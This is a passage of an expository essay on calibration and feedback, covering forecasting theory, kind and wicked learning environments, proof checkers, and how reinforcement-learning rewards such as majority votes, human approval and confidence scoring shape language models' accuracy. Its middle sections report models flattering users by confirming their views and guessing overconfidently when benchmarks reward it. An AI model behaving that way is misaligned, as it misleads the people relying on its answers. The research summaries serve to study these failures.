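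Dawid thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system for diagnosing patients, and change or replace them if they conflict with a long record of results. He admitted that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards. A forecaster who says 30% has already taken his past results into account. If he then changes the figure to 20% because of those results, he has given one event two probabilities on the same information. Roush's recalibration rule has the same problem when forecasts are sequential. Dawid also saw no guarantee that an incoherent forecaster would be better calibrated than a coherent one.

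Kadane found the theorem less troubling, because no finite run of outcomes settles what happens in the long run, and an ideal forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible run. But Kadane pointed out that nobody could foresee every observation and discovery that might affect their forecasts, so real forecasters have good reason to reconsider.

### Is it arrogant to expect calibration?

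Dawid left open whether some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could be. This is because it could snow whenever the forecaster gives snow less than a 50% chance and stay clear otherwise, in which case his low forecasts would always be too low and his high forecasts too high.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, goes further, using a game in which two players create an endless weather record by taking turns to add a finite run of days. The second player tries to spoil the forecaster's calibration. On each turn, she keeps choosing the weather he thinks less likely until the average gap between forecast and outcome reaches at least a quarter, either on his high forecasts or on his low ones. The first player can add as many days that improve the forecaster's calibration as she likes,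 but the second can always undo their effect.

Mathematicians call a set of records "meagre" if the second player can always keep the final record out of it, and they often describe its members as rare. In this sense calibration is rare for every forecaster, yet every Bayesian forecaster is certain that they will achieve it. Belot thinks this casts doubt on the idea that rational people must be Bayesians.

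In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply to a closely related argument by Belot by applying the same standard to a fair coin. The second player can always add a long run of heads, so the records in which the proportion of heads settles at one half are also meagre. It would then be arrogant to be certain that a fair coin will land heads half the time in the long run. To meet the stricter of the two standards they attribute to Belot, you would have to be certain that the proportion of heads will keep swinging forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

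Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed such strong standards, and that his argument has a more convincing version. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument as one against Bayesians who give every statement an exact probability, but thinks it doesn't neatly extend to those who allow imprecise probabilities.

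The coin example is a good reason not to equate "meagre" with "unlikely", but Dawid's worry doesn't depend on equating them. Real forecasters often turn out to be miscalibrated, so it seems unreasonable for any of them to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated.

### Kind and wicked environments

Outcomes can also mislead people. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell a story about a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and those he expected to develop typhoid invariably did, because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

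The doctor had plenty of clear feedback, but his examinations caused the outcomes that seemed to confirm his forecasts. An outcome is a good check on a judgement only if it doesn't depend on that judgement.

Hogarth had earlier used this story to introduce the idea of a "wicked" learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth and colleagues define the difference by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random differences, but differ systematically in a wicked one, where collecting more cases of the same sort may not help.

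Feedback is often selective. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have done. If the recruits also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is.

Suppose our doctor sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an embolism. She suspects one in 150 of them and orders scans, which find 60. She can learn that her suspicions are right 40% of the time, and adjust her confidence. But she has sent home 40 patients with an embolism. If they recover or go to another hospital, she may never hear about them. Scanning more of the patients she suspects won't reveal these mistakes, but scanning 100 of the others at random would reveal about five.

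People's reactions to early results can also cut off their feedback. Suppose 100 doctors each try a treatment that works for 70% of patients, and give it up if it fails the first time. About 30 will give up a good treatment and never see the results that would have changed their minds. Doctors who get lucky the first time they try a bad treatment will keep using it and soon see it fail. This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect.

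Noise in the feedback causes a different problem. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident in each of her yes-or-no diagnoses and is right 90% of the time. The hospital checks them against a test that is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of her. Her diagnoses will agree with the test only 82% of the time ($0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$), so she will look overconfident when she isn't. If the hospital instead uses discharge notes that copy her diagnosis, she will seem to be right every time, like Roxanne's gauge.

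Experience makes people's intuitions trustworthy only when the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, which draws on Kahneman and Klein (2009) among others. A predictable task can still involve chance. Poker players can learn which bets are favourable even though they will lose some of them. Someone who picks individual stocks gets frequent feedback but few reliable signs to learn from, because the price already reflects most of what people know. In many professions, only part of the work meets these conditions. A nurse who has learned to recognise the early signs of infection in babies may feel equally confident predicting how they will be doing in five years, even if she has no special ability to do so.

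### Weather forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasters get unusually good feedback. They find out the next day whether it rained, whatever they predicted, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. The forecaster Brier described in 1950 was badly overconfident, but *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

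A passage from the book *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, compares weather forecasters with doctors. When the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. When the doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it. The doctors' average Brier score on those patients would be about 0.69, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* describes a more recent survey of over 550 primary care clinicians, who also overestimated the probability of disease in written cases, one of which involved pneumonia.

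Feedback may not explain the whole difference. Forecasters can start from a computer's prediction. Doctors may also give high figures partly out of caution, because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Still, people without special instruments can be well calibrated when they see clear outcomes. In a three-year tournament, thousands of people forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%.

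Some forecasts are hard to check even after the outcome is known. A forecaster who updates her prediction for one election every day for 100 days makes 100 forecasts but sees only one result. Researchers have mostly studied calibration for forecasts that each have their own outcome. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) presents the first test designed for repeated forecasts of the same event.

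### Can people learn to be calibrated?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes calibration as a trainable habit, comparable to physical fitness. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had similar results.

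We would expect this if people were mainly learning to adjust their numbers. After 200 outcomes, the standard error on an 80% success rate is about three percentage points, so one session would be enough for Karl to learn to replace his 99% with something close to 80%. But the right adjustment depends on how often he is correct, which may be quite different for another kind of question.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a coherent person always expects to be calibrated if she knows how all her previous estimates turned out, but otherwise expects it only under further conditions. Suppose she estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. The two facts are unrelated, but if she suspects that she is generally overconfident, she should expect her errors on them to be related. Learning that she was far too sure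 about the tower would then be a reason to be less sure about mercury.

### When feedback makes people worse

Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 measurements of how feedback affected people's performance on many kinds of task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and chance variation couldn't account for this. The harm didn't depend simply on whether the feedback was positive or negative.

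One theory is that feedback becomes less effective as it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. A doctor who is told that she ranks in the bottom quarter of her department may think mostly about her reputation, but if someone shows her a clot she missed on a scan, she has something to look for next time.

These results show that a hospital can't assume its feedback works just because it is accurate. To find out, it has to compare doctors who receive the feedback with doctors who don't. The results don't show that people become worse calibrated when they learn whether they were right, because they concern performance in general and much of the feedback wasn't a record of confidence and outcomes.

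### Proof checkers

In mathematics, an outside check can be immediate and almost free of noise. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Someone first has to formalise the proof by writing it in the program's language, including all the steps a human reader would fill in.

The classification of finite simple groups shows why mathematicians might want this. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. According to Scientific American (2015), the proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Few people could check it all, and Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the roles of trust and consensus as part of its history.

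A contributor to the Lean community forum (2024) thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

Expert readers may overlook an error in a proof because they know what the argument is meant to show and supply a missing step without noticing. Some of the language models that Naik and colleagues tested did the same with flawed proofs. A proof checker doesn't fill gaps in this way. Shared blind spots among the people or AI systems writing the proof therefore matter less, because the checker will reject a faulty step however many of them think it is correct.

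Using the checker still requires some trust. It can contain programming errors, though its core is usually small enough for experts to inspect. It also relies on whatever axioms its users give it. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) formally states the classification theorem for finite simple groups without formalising the proof. To leave out proofs, it allows an axiom from which any statement follows. This was convenient for the paper's purpose, but with that axiom Lean would also accept a proof that 0 equals 1. Anyone who relies on a finished proof should therefore check its axioms, which Lean can list.

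The checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone defines "simple group" so badly that no group fits the definition. Every finite simple group would then trivially be on the list, and Lean would accept a very short proof of this. If the same person or AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, one misunderstanding could affect both.

A proof checker would expose some wrong definitions but miss others. If a mistake in the definition of a sporadic group left the real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound checker shouldn't accept any proof of it. But if someone added a 27th group that isn't simple, the theorem would still be true, because it states only that every finite simple group is on the list. A person therefore has to compare the definitions with what mathematicians mean by these terms, which is far less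 work than reading 15,000 pages. One way to test a definition is to prove familiar facts from it, such as the number of elements in a particular group. The forum contributor expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define, but thought proving anything about those definitions would be much harder.

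## How do training signals shape a model's accuracy and confidence?

Developers can use a proof checker's verdict to correct one proof or to reward a language model during training. A self-check at the time of answering changes only that answer, while a reward changes the model and therefore all its later answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times and each answer gets a score. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four out of ten answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.4, so the algorithm makes the right answers more likely. It would do the same for any high-scoring answers, whatever the scores measure, so the source of the scores matters a great deal.

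### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers who don't have the correct answers can train a model by treating its most common answer as correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that trained a Qwen2.5 model this way. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the model's majority answer was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards.

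Training a model to give its own most common answer can make its individual answers more accurate. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, training makes the right answer more frequent. This explains only part of the benefit, because the most common answer was already right. It doesn't explain how the most common answer can change from wrong to right.

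Wilson and colleagues explain this by the way training combines questions. The algorithm adds up the adjustments from hundreds of questions in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong majority vote on one question therefore does little damage if the other questions push the model in the right direction. In one training run, 13 of 66 hard problems that started with a wrong majority answer had a correct one after 20 training steps, though the model hadn't trained on those problems. That is about three times as many as repeating the vote would produce by chance.

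Random errors in the reward do surprisingly little harm. Suppose each mark $r$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. The average mark for an answer is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon(1-r)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)r.$$

If each mark has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the expected mark is $\varepsilon$ plus the correct mark multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. The added $\varepsilon$ makes no difference, because the algorithm only compares answers with one another. If 30% of marks are wrong, the signal is 40% as strong but still favours correct answers, and the random variation around it mostly cancels out over many questions.

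Marking errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues compared flipping marks at random with failing the longest correct answers and passing the shortest wrong ones. They measured how closely the resulting adjustment to the model matched the one from correct marks, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

| Share of marks flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped according to length |
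|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The scores are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1. Majority voting mismarked 7.5% of answers and still scored 1.00, because its mistakes on different questions were almost unrelated.

Over a whole training run, correct answers were still a better reward than voting. They raised the majority accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voting raised it to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues trained only this model, for a short time, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

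### How training can reinforce a mistake

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens. Suppose six out of 16 answers agree on the same wrong answer, four are right, and the rest are split among other wrong answers. The algorithm rewards the six and discourages the four, so the wrong answer wins more votes the next time and becomes harder to correct.

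A common way of scaling rewards makes this worse. If a share $f$ of the answers agree with the majority, each of them gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Some training rewards a model for giving the answer it gives most often. The push toward each agreeing answer is 0.5 when 80% of the answers agree and 2 when only 20% do, so it is stronger when there is less agreement. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes withholding this reward unless one answer clearly wins. This excludes weak majorities, but the model can still be rewarded for a mistake it makes nearly every time.

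*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small Qwen2.5 model trained on the majority vote among its own answers to problems from a difficult mathematics competition. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model's answers came to agree with each other almost completely, while its accuracy fell from an already low level to zero. Someone who measured only agreement would have thought the training was going well.

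Some methods reward a model's certainty instead of its votes. This creates an error shared across questions, because the reward always favours confident answers. A model that was 99% confident in everything it said would earn a high reward. Wilson and colleagues tested one such reward. After adjustment for answer length, it scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

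*TRUER* (2026) points out that asking the model to check the votes may not help if the check repeats the same reasoning errors. A few correct answers can help a lot. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that wrong votes were the main cause of collapse. In that study, correcting the wrong votes with the most influence on training prevented collapse, but other ways of choosing which votes to correct did not.

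### Learning from its own verdicts

A model can also judge its solutions one by one and learn to prefer those it approves. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model has to work out from their statements who always lies.

The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The researchers discarded solutions with mixed verdicts and trained the model to prefer approved solutions to rejected ones. For comparison, they did the same using correct answers in place of the model's verdicts. The first round of training used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used puzzles with four or five. The table shows Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people.

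| Training | Using its own verdicts | Using correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two rounds | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 8 to 13 percentage points, but the upper figure compares one round of self-training with two rounds using correct answers. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two. The self-training results also come from the best of several settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. The worst setting reached only 40.1% in the second round, and nobody could know which setting to choose without correct answers.

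When Gemma 3 12B, a larger model, trained itself by criticising and revising its own solutions, its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% reached by training with correct answers. The same method didn't help a 1B model, which often changed correct solutions into wrong ones. Self-training therefore seems to work only if the model is already fairly good at checking solutions.

Self-training also seems to work better when solutions are easy to check. When the 4B model trained on more open-ended problems, its accuracy on the 500 competition problems rose by only 1.6 points. Qi and colleagues found that self-training made a single answer more likely to be right, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. The model had mostly become more likely to give answers it could already find.

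### Rewarding correct answers

If developers have correct answers, or tests that a program must pass, they can reward the model for being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

When the researchers asked the trained model how sure it was of its answers, its ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.50), and their Brier score was 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores, because it would be wrong 37% of the time, with a penalty of 1 for each mistake. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.53 to 0.37, but apparently only because accuracy had risen. On six other question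 sets, accuracy barely changed and the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

This is to be expected, since the reward didn't depend on the model's confidence. The reward was the same for a lucky guess as for an answer the model knew, and no lower for a wrong answer than for admitting ignorance.

Correct answers can also teach a model to check its work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. Each batch for the second group contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by approving everything. The table shows how accurately the models judged another model's solutions, and their average accuracy on six collections of problems.

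| Qwen2.5 model | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to solve problems didn't reliably improve their checking, but models trained to check became about as good at solving as models trained to solve, and they needed less text to reach an answer. The results varied between sets of problems. On one set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 11.7% after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve.

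The smallest model also became better at using its own verdicts. Before training, counting its verdicts alongside its votes hardly improved its results and sometimes made them worse. After it learned to check, counting the verdicts raised its accuracy on the 500 competition problems from 55.2% to 56.4%.

These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues, whose models had to learn from their own verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Chen and colleagues instead used correct answers to tell the model which verdicts were mistaken. They tested only fairly small models on mathematics, so the benefit may not extend to other tasks.

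### Rewarding human approval

Many tasks, such as giving advice about a difficult colleague, have no list of correct answers. Developers can instead ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the second model is called a reward model.

People may approve of an answer because it is persuasive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Suppose a rater compares a confident wrong answer with a cautious right one, and picks the wrong one unless she notices the mistake. If she notices it 60% of the time, she picks the wrong answer 40% of the time. If training makes mistakes harder to spot, so that she notices only 30%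 of them, she picks the wrong answer 70% of the time, even though it is no more accurate.

People may also approve of answers that agree with them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* attributes models' tendency to agree with users (sycophancy) to training on human feedback. It warns that a model asked to assess a researcher's interpretation may simply confirm it. People, too, sometimes adjust their views to suit an audience. If a model agrees with our tired doctor because she said she suspects an embolism, its answer is not an independent check on her judgement.

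The harm this does probably depends on the task. Wilson and colleagues tested an existing reward model on mathematics problems and found that its errors were more alike from question to question than those of any other reward they measured. Even so, it scored 0.98 for pushing the model in the right direction. Right and wrong answers may be easier to tell apart in mathematics than in advice about a colleague.

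*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of human approval from that of other rewards. The paper also cites research in which human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so training on human approval can make models more accurate when raters recognise the truth.

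### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models also encourage overconfidence. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers want their models to do well on such tests, so they have a reason to favour models that guess.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It is certain of 60 answers, all of them right, and 25% confident in each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will get about ten right and 30 wrong. Whether it should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

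| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it answers only when certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

We can work out the general rule for when to answer. Give one point for a right answer, take away $c$ for a wrong one, and give zero for "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p-(1-p)c$$

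if it answers. This is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and zero for declining to answer. If a wrong answer also earns zero, the model should guess whenever it has some chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

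The rule works well only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If a mistake loses nine points, Karl should decline to answer, because he is right only 80% of the time. But he thinks he is right 99% of the time, so he answers everything, expecting to gain 0.9 points per question, and loses one point per question on average. The scoring penalizes his overconfidence, but he still has to learn that he is overconfident.

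Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree. The table shows how this precaution affected accuracy on an ordinary test, and the average score when the researchers told the models they would in effect lose one point for each mistake.

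| Model | Accuracy without precaution | Accuracy with precaution | Penalised score without precaution | Penalised score with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The precaution lowered every model's score on the ordinary test and raised it on the one with a penalty. Stating the penalty also helped. Without the precaution, GPT-5's penalised score was only 0.05 when the researchers didn't say how they would mark the test. But when each mistake lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had never answered, even though the researchers had stated the penalty.

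The researchers changed the instructions and the scoring but didn't train the models with these penalties. Their results therefore show how a test can favour a more cautious model, but not how well a penalty would work in a training reward.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues did change the training reward. Their model stated a confidence $q$ with each answer, and its reward was one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty:

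$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

One might worry that the model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. But if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model states $q=p$, which gives $p^2$. This value rises with $p$, the probability that the answer is right, so the reward favors both choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

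Some other proper scores lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would expect a reward of about −0.31 even if it stated its confidence honestly. It could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The new reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. The other questions in the table came from six collections that the model hadn't been trained on, covering general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

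| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration gap | HotpotQA: AUC | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration gap | Other questions: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

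Discrimination improved too, so the model hadn't just learned to lower all its confidence estimates by the same amount. In a separate mathematics experiment, scoring confidence reduced the calibration gap from 0.26 to 0.10.

HotpotQA may have been unusually well suited to teaching the model when to doubt its answers. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model could often see that it lacked information. What it learned carried over partly to other kinds of questions, but its confidence on those was still off by 21 percentage points on average, far worse than on the kind for which it had received feedback.

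*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this method can reward only the confidence levels a model produces during training. If the model always states 90% or more, training can't reinforce an answer of 40%, even when 40% would have earned a better reward.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained to state their confidence tend to use only a few numbers, and the same ones for right and wrong answers. It proposes a measure of confidence that training can adjust directly, without the model writing a number. In its experiments on mathematics and programming, this produced better accuracy and calibration than the comparison methods.

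## Does having to answer to others improve judgement?

People who expect to have to defend what they say may judge differently before anyone has responded, whereas a reward can change a model's answers only after someone or something has scored earlier ones. Suppose our tired doctor has to present her diagnosis at a morning meeting. Her colleagues may raise objections she wouldn't have thought of, such as that a drug could explain the symptoms. If she knows about the meeting in advance, she may also look for objections herself before she decides.

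In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's judgements, or answer for their results, to others. Suppose a clinician has to justify her judgement about a patient at a meeting with colleagues. Any objections they raise are external correction. Her preparation for the meeting is still internal monitoring, because nobody has told her anything new about the patient. It can help only if she knows something relevant that she wouldn't otherwise have used.

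### Did reasoning evolve for argument?

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could exchange arguments. Many psychologists have assumed instead that its purpose is to help individuals correct their own mistaken intuitions.

Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah and Martin, a couple choosing between two flats. Sarah has little reason to change her mind if Martin just says he prefers the one in Brooklyn, but if he says the rent is lower, she can weigh that whether or not she trusts his taste. He doesn't have to prepare for every possible objection, because it takes less effort to wait and see which ones she raises. Mercier therefore expects people to be biased and "lazy" when they produce arguments. He expects listeners to be demanding enough to resist bad arguments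 but willing to accept good ones, even from people they distrust. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect their ratings.

Group discussion lets people judge one another's arguments. In an experiment that David Moshman and Molly Geil published in 1998, only 9% of students working alone solved a card puzzle like the ones Kruger and Dunning used, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Group size explains part of the difference. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, about 40% of groups will include someone who could solve it alone. Discussion seems to have helped many of the other groups find the answer together. However, the 9% comes from only 32 students. If the true figure were 20%, about 70% of groups would include a solver, and discussion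 would only have had to spread the right answer.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would accept their own arguments if they thought someone else had made them. The researchers gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain each answer. The participants then saw each problem again with someone else's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and explanation as another person's, and told the participant they had given a different answer.

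About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the trick. The main analysis covered 108 participants who hadn't noticed it, and 56% of them rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers. A second experiment found a similar overall rejection rate of 58%.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who noticed the trick tended to be better at the logic problems, and that the rest may not have been paying much attention. But inattention wouldn't explain why the rest rejected their own bad arguments more often than their good ones.

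Another reason for caution is that critical thinking can't explain all of the improvement on the switched problem, where the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%. The researchers told people who had originally been wrong that they had given the right answer. If people had kept the answer credited to them 56% of the time, whether or not it was right, 51% would have ended up with the right one. About half the improvement could therefore have come from the switch itself.

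A more basic objection is that these results don't show why reasoning evolved. Groups tend to do better than individuals if their members make different mistakes and can recognise a good answer. Trouche and colleagues also note that people are uncritical of other people's arguments when they agree with the conclusion. How critically people judge an argument may therefore depend on whether they already accept its conclusion, which many theories of biased reasoning could explain. Other critics argue that even if reasoning began as a tool for argument, people now use it to reflect and to make important decisions of their own.

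The claim that listeners are objective is also hard to test. If a listener rejects a good argument, Mercier can say that she judged it fairly but had stronger reasons on the other side. He acknowledges that how people evaluate arguments is harder to measure than how they produce them.

Whatever the origin of reasoning, Mercier's account suggests that discussion helps most when people disagree. If they already agree, they may keep adding arguments that nobody examines, and their views may become more extreme. A meeting of doctors who trained together and all suspect an embolism may only make the tired doctor more confident.

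Expecting an argument could also make judgement worse. *Why Do Humans Reason?* warns that people who prepare to defend an opinion may distort the evidence or favour decisions that are easy to justify over better ones. The doctor could spend the hour before the meeting looking for errors in her diagnosis or collecting reasons to keep it.

### Known and unknown audiences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what leads people to do each of these. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed people a stranger's answers to 16 questions from a personality test and asked them to predict how the stranger had answered 16 more. Some participants learned before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions, others learned this only after seeing them, and a third group expected to remain anonymous.

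Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They also formed more complex impressions of the stranger. The second group had probably already formed an impression by the time they learned they would have to do so.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected to remain anonymous, while the rest expected to explain their views to a liberal participant, a conservative participant, or one whose views they didn't know. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating their position, and the other half did so afterwards.

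Trained raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed would score 1. Someone torn between punishing terrible crimes and risking the execution of an innocent person would score 3. The last two columns of the table show the positions people stated, from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
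|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Tetlock and colleagues identified three responses to accountability. When people knew the audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position, they conformed, shifting their views towards those of the liberal or conservative listener. When they didn't know the audience's views, they couldn't conform, and they wrote the most complex thoughts of any group. The researchers call this pre-emptive self-criticism, because people seemed to be anticipating objections from any direction. When people had already stated a position, accountability made their thoughts simpler, as they looked for reasons why they had been right. The researchers call this defensive bolstering.

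People's thinking narrowed only when they had taken a position and expected to defend it. Among people who expected to remain anonymous, thoughts were about equally complex before and after they took a position.

Even the most complex thoughts averaged only about 2 out of 7. The experiment also doesn't show that self-criticism made people's views more accurate, because nobody can mark an opinion on capital punishment as right or wrong. Tetlock and Kim's study is better evidence of improved accuracy, because participants were predicting answers that the strangers had already given.

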